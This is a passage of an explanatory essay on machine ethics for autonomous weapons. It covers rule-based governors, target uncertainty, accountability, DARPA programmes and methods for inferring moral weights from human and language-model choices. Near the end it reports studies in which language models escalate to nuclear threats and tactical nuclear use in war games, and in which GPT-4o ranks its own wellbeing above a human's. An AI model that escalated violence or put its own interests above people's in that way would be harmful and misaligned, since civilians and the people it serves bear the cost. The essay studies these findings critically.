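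The US Army also teaches its soldiers to start with rules. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, summarise the method in the Army's *Soldier's Guide*. A soldier first rules out any course of action that breaks an absolute prohibition, such as torturing a prisoner for information that would save lives. She then asks whether the bad effects outweigh the good. She must also consider whether the circumstances favour one of the conflicting rules or values, and finally do a "gut check" on whether the action seems right. The governor has no equivalent of these last two steps.

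### Uncertainty about who is a civilian

The governor handles uncertain targets with a minimum level of certainty that is set before the mission. If the minimum is 95% and the robot is 90% sure that a man is a soldier, it can't fire at him, but it could move to get a better view. The minimum limits the risk of each attack but not the total risk.

A robot that weighs options also needs a minimum level of certainty before it fires, but that level depends on the target. Suppose it counts stopping an ordinary soldier as a gain of 1 and killing a civilian as a loss of 14. It will fire if it is more than 14/15, or 93%, sure that the man is a soldier and not a civilian. If the possible soldier is a sniper, and stopping him counts as a gain of 10, it will fire if it is more than 14/24, or 58%, sure.

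Both designs fail if the robot's certainty is wrong. Suppose 100 Purple soldiers are hiding among 2,000 villagers, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of the people in each group. It will label 95 soldiers and 100 villagers as soldiers, so more than half of the people it picks out will be villagers. At a base with 5,000 soldiers and 20 civilian cooks, the same classifier would pick out 4,750 soldiers and one cook. A robot that reported 95% certainty in both places would be badly wrong in the village.

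Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would be able to identify targets accurately, but admitted that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. They expected that robots would eventually do better than people. Kwik and colleagues reply that a weapon with this weakness may still be lawful in areas without civilians, where Zając also proposed using autonomous weapons. Limiting it to such areas would rule out using it in the village, where Green most needs to tell people apart.

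### Checking the program

Even if its robots had perfect sensors, Green would want proof that their software would never make them fire when they shouldn't. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, show that no program can provide such proof in every case. They imagine an engineer with a criminal past who writes the software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The robot has the complete code, and one of its two choices is clearly right, but no algorithm can always determine which.

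The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program, A, could. Someone could then write a program that runs A on its own code, then runs forever if A predicts that it will stop and stops if A predicts that it won't, so A would be wrong either way. The same kind of reasoning shows that no program can always tell whether a particular instruction, such as a command to fire, will ever run.

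Englert and colleagues admit that their example is artificial. The proof rules out a checker that works for all software, but engineers can write software that is simple enough to check. Ten true-or-false statements, for example, have only 1,024 combinations, and a computer could test the governor's rules on every one. This could prove that the governor always blocks an attack when the statement "the target is near a landmark" is true, but not that the statement is true whenever a landmark is nearby, because that depends on the sensors and maps.

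### Tracing responsibility to people

If a robot kills a villager by mistake, somebody should have to answer for it. St Amant and colleagues argue that the robot can't, because robots aren't moral agents. A robot doesn't care what happens to anyone, including itself, so blame and punishment mean nothing to it. It is also unclear which robot would be to blame. The one that fired may have exact copies, may have received new software since, or may depend on programs running on distant servers. Engineers who find a fault in one robot will sensibly change all its copies, but nobody would punish a person for what someone just like them had done.

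Some philosophers think today's robots can be moral agents to a limited extent. Accepting this wouldn't excuse the people who built and deployed the robot, any more than a soldier's guilt excuses the officer who gave the order.

St Amant and colleagues trace responsibility to the people who plan and command the operation, those who build and test the robot, and those who design the training and procedures for working with it. A person is accountable only if they could have foreseen the moral problem and chosen an alternative. In their example, a military convoy in Iraq includes driverless trucks. Insurgents are known to stop convoys to ambush them, so the trucks have orders to halt only in an emergency. When a young man steps into the road, a truck hits him.

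If a sudden dust storm had blinded the truck's sensors, nobody would be accountable for the failure to detect him. If conditions were as expected, the people who set up the operation would be accountable. The engineers would share responsibility if they hadn't told the commander about the sensors' limits. The report doesn't explain how to decide whether a particular person is accountable, which would require weighing the evidence.

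These criteria could leave nobody responsible for a failure that no one foresaw. Zurek and colleagues close part of this gap by requiring commanders to know enough about a device's reliability and likely behaviour before they use it. A commander who sends robots into the village without asking how often they mistake villagers for soldiers can't plead ignorance. Some designs record responsibility in advance. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, built a prototype that gives advice about responsibility before a mission. In Arkin's wider design, an operator who overrides a restriction on the robot's weapons has to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an outside review.

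### Benchmarks and current US policy

In December 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced seven contracts to look for a way to test such machines, under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). According to DARPA (2024), the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, not to build weapons or write their software. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The contractors, which include Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, are developing simulations that can generate many variations of a scenario with increasing difficulty.

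In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the planned measure to the readiness levels engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. Keller describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme, so it should finish around the end of 2026. In May 2025, Duality AI, which makes software for building detailed virtual copies of real places and machines, announced that it would work with two of the contractors, CoVar and Kitware (Duality AI, 2025).

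Variations on the village case would make a useful test. If a robot chose the air strike when the assault would cause 700 civilian casualties, testers could lower the figure gradually to find where its choice changed. But they would still need a standard for where it should change, and experts disagreed even about the original case. DARPA also treats following the commander's intent as a key part of the values it wants to measure, but a robot could do well on that measure by carrying out a bad plan.

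The US armed forces are adopting autonomous systems quickly. A 2023 Defense Department directive required autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In June 2026, the president told the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In July, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to say which machines a rule about autonomous weapons covers.

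In September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it operating by October 2027. Setting up the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive machines. The mission statement Vincent quotes doesn't mention civilians or rules on when the machines may fire.

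## Learning moral weights from choices and from text

A robot that weighs options needs values for civilians, soldiers and landmarks, which someone usually has to assign. Researchers can instead observe people's choices and infer the utilities that would explain them. The Metric of Evil and the REV model use a simple version of this method, with weights fitted to expert panels. Newer studies use many thousands of choices, and some apply the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

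### From choices to utilities

The usual tool is a random-utility model, which treats each choice as the result of utilities plus random error. In a common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*U*(A) − *U*(B))))

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%.

Suppose 100 officers consider the village case and 70 choose the air strike. The strike's utility is then higher than the assault's by ln(70/30), or 0.85. This doesn't give a weight for civilians, because many combinations of values would produce the same difference. So the researchers ask about an assault with 350 civilian casualties instead of 700, and only 30 officers choose the strike. If every casualty of a given kind counts the same, the officers would split evenly at 525 civilian casualties. Those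 would be as bad as the strike's 4,935 extra combatant casualties, so one civilian counts as much as 9.4 combatants.

The method assumes that the utilities stay the same from one question to the next, and that the errors are random and unrelated to how the researchers ask the questions. It doesn't separate weak preferences from careless answers. If the officers had split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, the weight would still be 9.4, but the utility differences would be half as large. The method also doesn't distinguish 100 officers who all waver from 70 who are sure of one answer and 30 who are sure of the other. In the second case, 9.4 may not describe any individual officer.

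An officer who would choose the strike however great the military disadvantage doesn't fit the formula, because a probability of 100% requires an infinite difference in utility. Fitting software often deals with this by pulling extreme values towards zero, which turns an absolute refusal into a large but finite weight.

People's errors aren't always random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 paper on the human ratings used to train AI, compares ratings of requests that differ only in wording. About one person in six changed their rating by more than 30 points, and the largest change was 100 points. If a wording shifts most people's ratings in the same direction, asking more people won't remove the error.

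### Copying a medic's priorities

DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a programme to match AI systems' choices to those of particular people in decisions with no agreed right answer. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that developers normally test an AI system against answers that people agree on. The programme instead measures how closely a system's choices match those of a trusted human.

The programme began with battlefield triage, deciding whom to treat first. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote triage scenarios and labelled the possible choices as high or low on attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. *ALIGN* (2025) presents software for comparing automated decision makers. In one of its examples, the more seriously injured patient is a thief. The baseline decision maker treats the thief first because of the injuries,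 but one set to give moral desert a high priority might not.

Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes one developer's system, in which a language model scores each option on each attribute and a regression, a statistical formula, turns the scores into a recommendation. The system needs only a few examples of a person's decisions to adapt to that person.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report a test with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

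- how far a medic takes account of a patient's responsibility for the situation
- how far a medic favours their own unit
- how much weight a medic gives to their own safety
- whether a medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions by a baseline program, a program set to a profile like theirs and one set to a profile unlike theirs, and rated how much they trusted each. Participants trusted a program more when its profile was closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the matched program or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Because they had to pick one of the two programs, this doesn't show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves.

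British and American scientists ran similar trials in England in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an article by the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, reports that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had been judging was an AI, but it gives no numerical results. The programme's second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and extends the work to cybersecurity and to delegation without human supervision. The goal is to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%.

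People can come to trust a program because it copies their faults. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy breaks this rule. A program that matched her choices perfectly would break it too, and she might trust the program more because it chose as she did.

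### Utilities inferred from language models

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might pick up moral weights that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such weights in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

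They then fitted a random-utility model in which every outcome has an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*:

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average utility is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A 76% of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better its fitted utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

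To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, *N*, in each outcome and fitted the utility curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each nationality. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

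The researchers describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" these lives, but their prompt only asked which of two states of the world the model preferred. It didn't specify that saving the person in one option meant letting the person in the other die, so the model may have been comparing two pieces of news. The logarithm would also be a poor guide for a planner, because under it saving 11 people for certain is better than an even chance of saving 1 or 100, although the gamble saves about 50 on average.

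### How stable the preferences are

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models begin or carry out the tasks they chose, and again found more consistent preferences in more capable models. The tasks included sorting lists and answering questions, so the result doesn't directly support the exchange rates between lives.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, another 2026 paper, shows why a utility formula can fit so easily. When a model has to answer with a single token, roughly a word or a letter, it picks the token using the first formula in this section, extended to any number of options. The model's internal scores for the possible answers take the place of utilities. The formula therefore always describes a single choice, but the scores may change when the options appear in a different order or alongside other options, so it is harder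 to find a utility that stays the same across these changes.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, though human life was one of the areas where they shifted most. The exchange rates were much less stable, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. A change of about that size, for example from ten soldiers per civilian to four, would be enough to reverse a choice based on casualties in the village case.

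In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a different test. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. Averaged over 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard at every step, although the models nearly always recognised the better version when they compared two versions directly. Larger models didn't do consistently better, but letting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped. The standard is strict because one small dip in preference counts as a failure, and preference did rise overall in most sequences. Models were more consistent about life and species than about religion or personal freedom.

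Even a consistent preference may not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%. This is good evidence against treating the utilities as goals that the models pursue. It is less relevant to a commander who asks a model to choose between two plans, because that is a forced choice like the ones the utilities predicted.

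### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of invented nations. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. In a US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

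In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which three models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each level at least once in a game.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
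| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war come from three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 never did. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's nuclear attacks or threats into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions involving concession or surrender.

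GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other details may also have contributed to the difference.

The largest of these studies uses single decisions instead of whole games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with five courses of action: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They asked each question five times and shuffled the options each time. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 lowest and GLM-4.7 highest, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

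GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap between under 2% of answers and 64% of games. Part of the gap comes from the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of such games. The rest must come from the situation, including an opponent that was also escalating.

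### Payoffs or prompts?

These choices don't reliably reveal the models' payoffs, for example whether GPT-5.2 gives a lower payoff to losing territory than to nuclear war. Payne's games always had a winner, and players won by knocking out the rival or by being ahead at the end. A model playing to win had little reason to concede, whatever value it placed on the lives of imaginary people. The models also played leaders whose profiles Payne had written, including one with a taste for risk.

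Jensen and colleagues found that the models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they advised. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. In the random-utility formula, that is a change of 1.4 in favour of the nuclear options, enough to raise the probability of choosing them from 50% to 80%. The models may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of judging what it should do, since they often referred to real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

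Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect. It raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for two other models, and had no clear effect on the rest.

Some of the variation had no visible cause. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A random-utility model can treat this variation as error and still produce an average utility, but a commander who asks only once may never learn that the next answer would have been different.

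### From what people choose to what is right

Even if the choices were perfectly stable, weights learned from them would describe only the people who chose, as the Metric's weights described its panel. A weight of 3 might predict the choices of a panel of Purple's officers as well as 9.4 predicts those of Green's officers, so predictive accuracy doesn't help to decide between the two weights.

Surveyed moral preferences differ between countries. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) scores countries on how strongly their participants preferred sparing more people over fewer, from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. The United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's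 score means that its participants had the weakest preference, not that they had none. A designer can't conclude from these scores that a car should give less weight to the number of people spared in Tokyo than in Chicago.

A defender of learned weights can reply that moral knowledge has to come from somewhere, and that the judgement of many informed people is better evidence than one commander's opinion. The Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument for this in 1785. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority has an 84% chance of being right, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

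The argument holds only if the judges are independent and better than chance. If each has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right 16% of the time. Officers who trained at the same staff college may make the same mistakes, as may language models trained on the same text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, so agreement among 23 models may be little stronger evidence than one model's answer.

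Choosing and informing the judges carefully makes the reply stronger. An army could consult people who know the facts, give them time to discuss the case, include those who would bear the harm, and discard answers that change with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues propose something similar for language models. They adjusted a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, which they simulated from US census data without real participants. This reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios.

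This reply gives Green a good reason to prefer a weight from a well-run panel to one that a programmer made up. But the reply assumes that the panel judges such questions well, which the panel's own choices can't establish. Green could first test the panel on clear cases, but passing would be weaker evidence that it judges well in cases as hard as the village.

This defence doesn't apply to In the Moment while it matches its program to one medic at a time, because there are no other judges to cancel out that medic's mistakes. Fitting the program to a whole panel would make the defence apply again, but might reduce the trust that In the Moment is meant to build. For example, if half of the medics strongly favour their own unit and the other half don't favour it at all, a program set to the average wouldn't match any of them.
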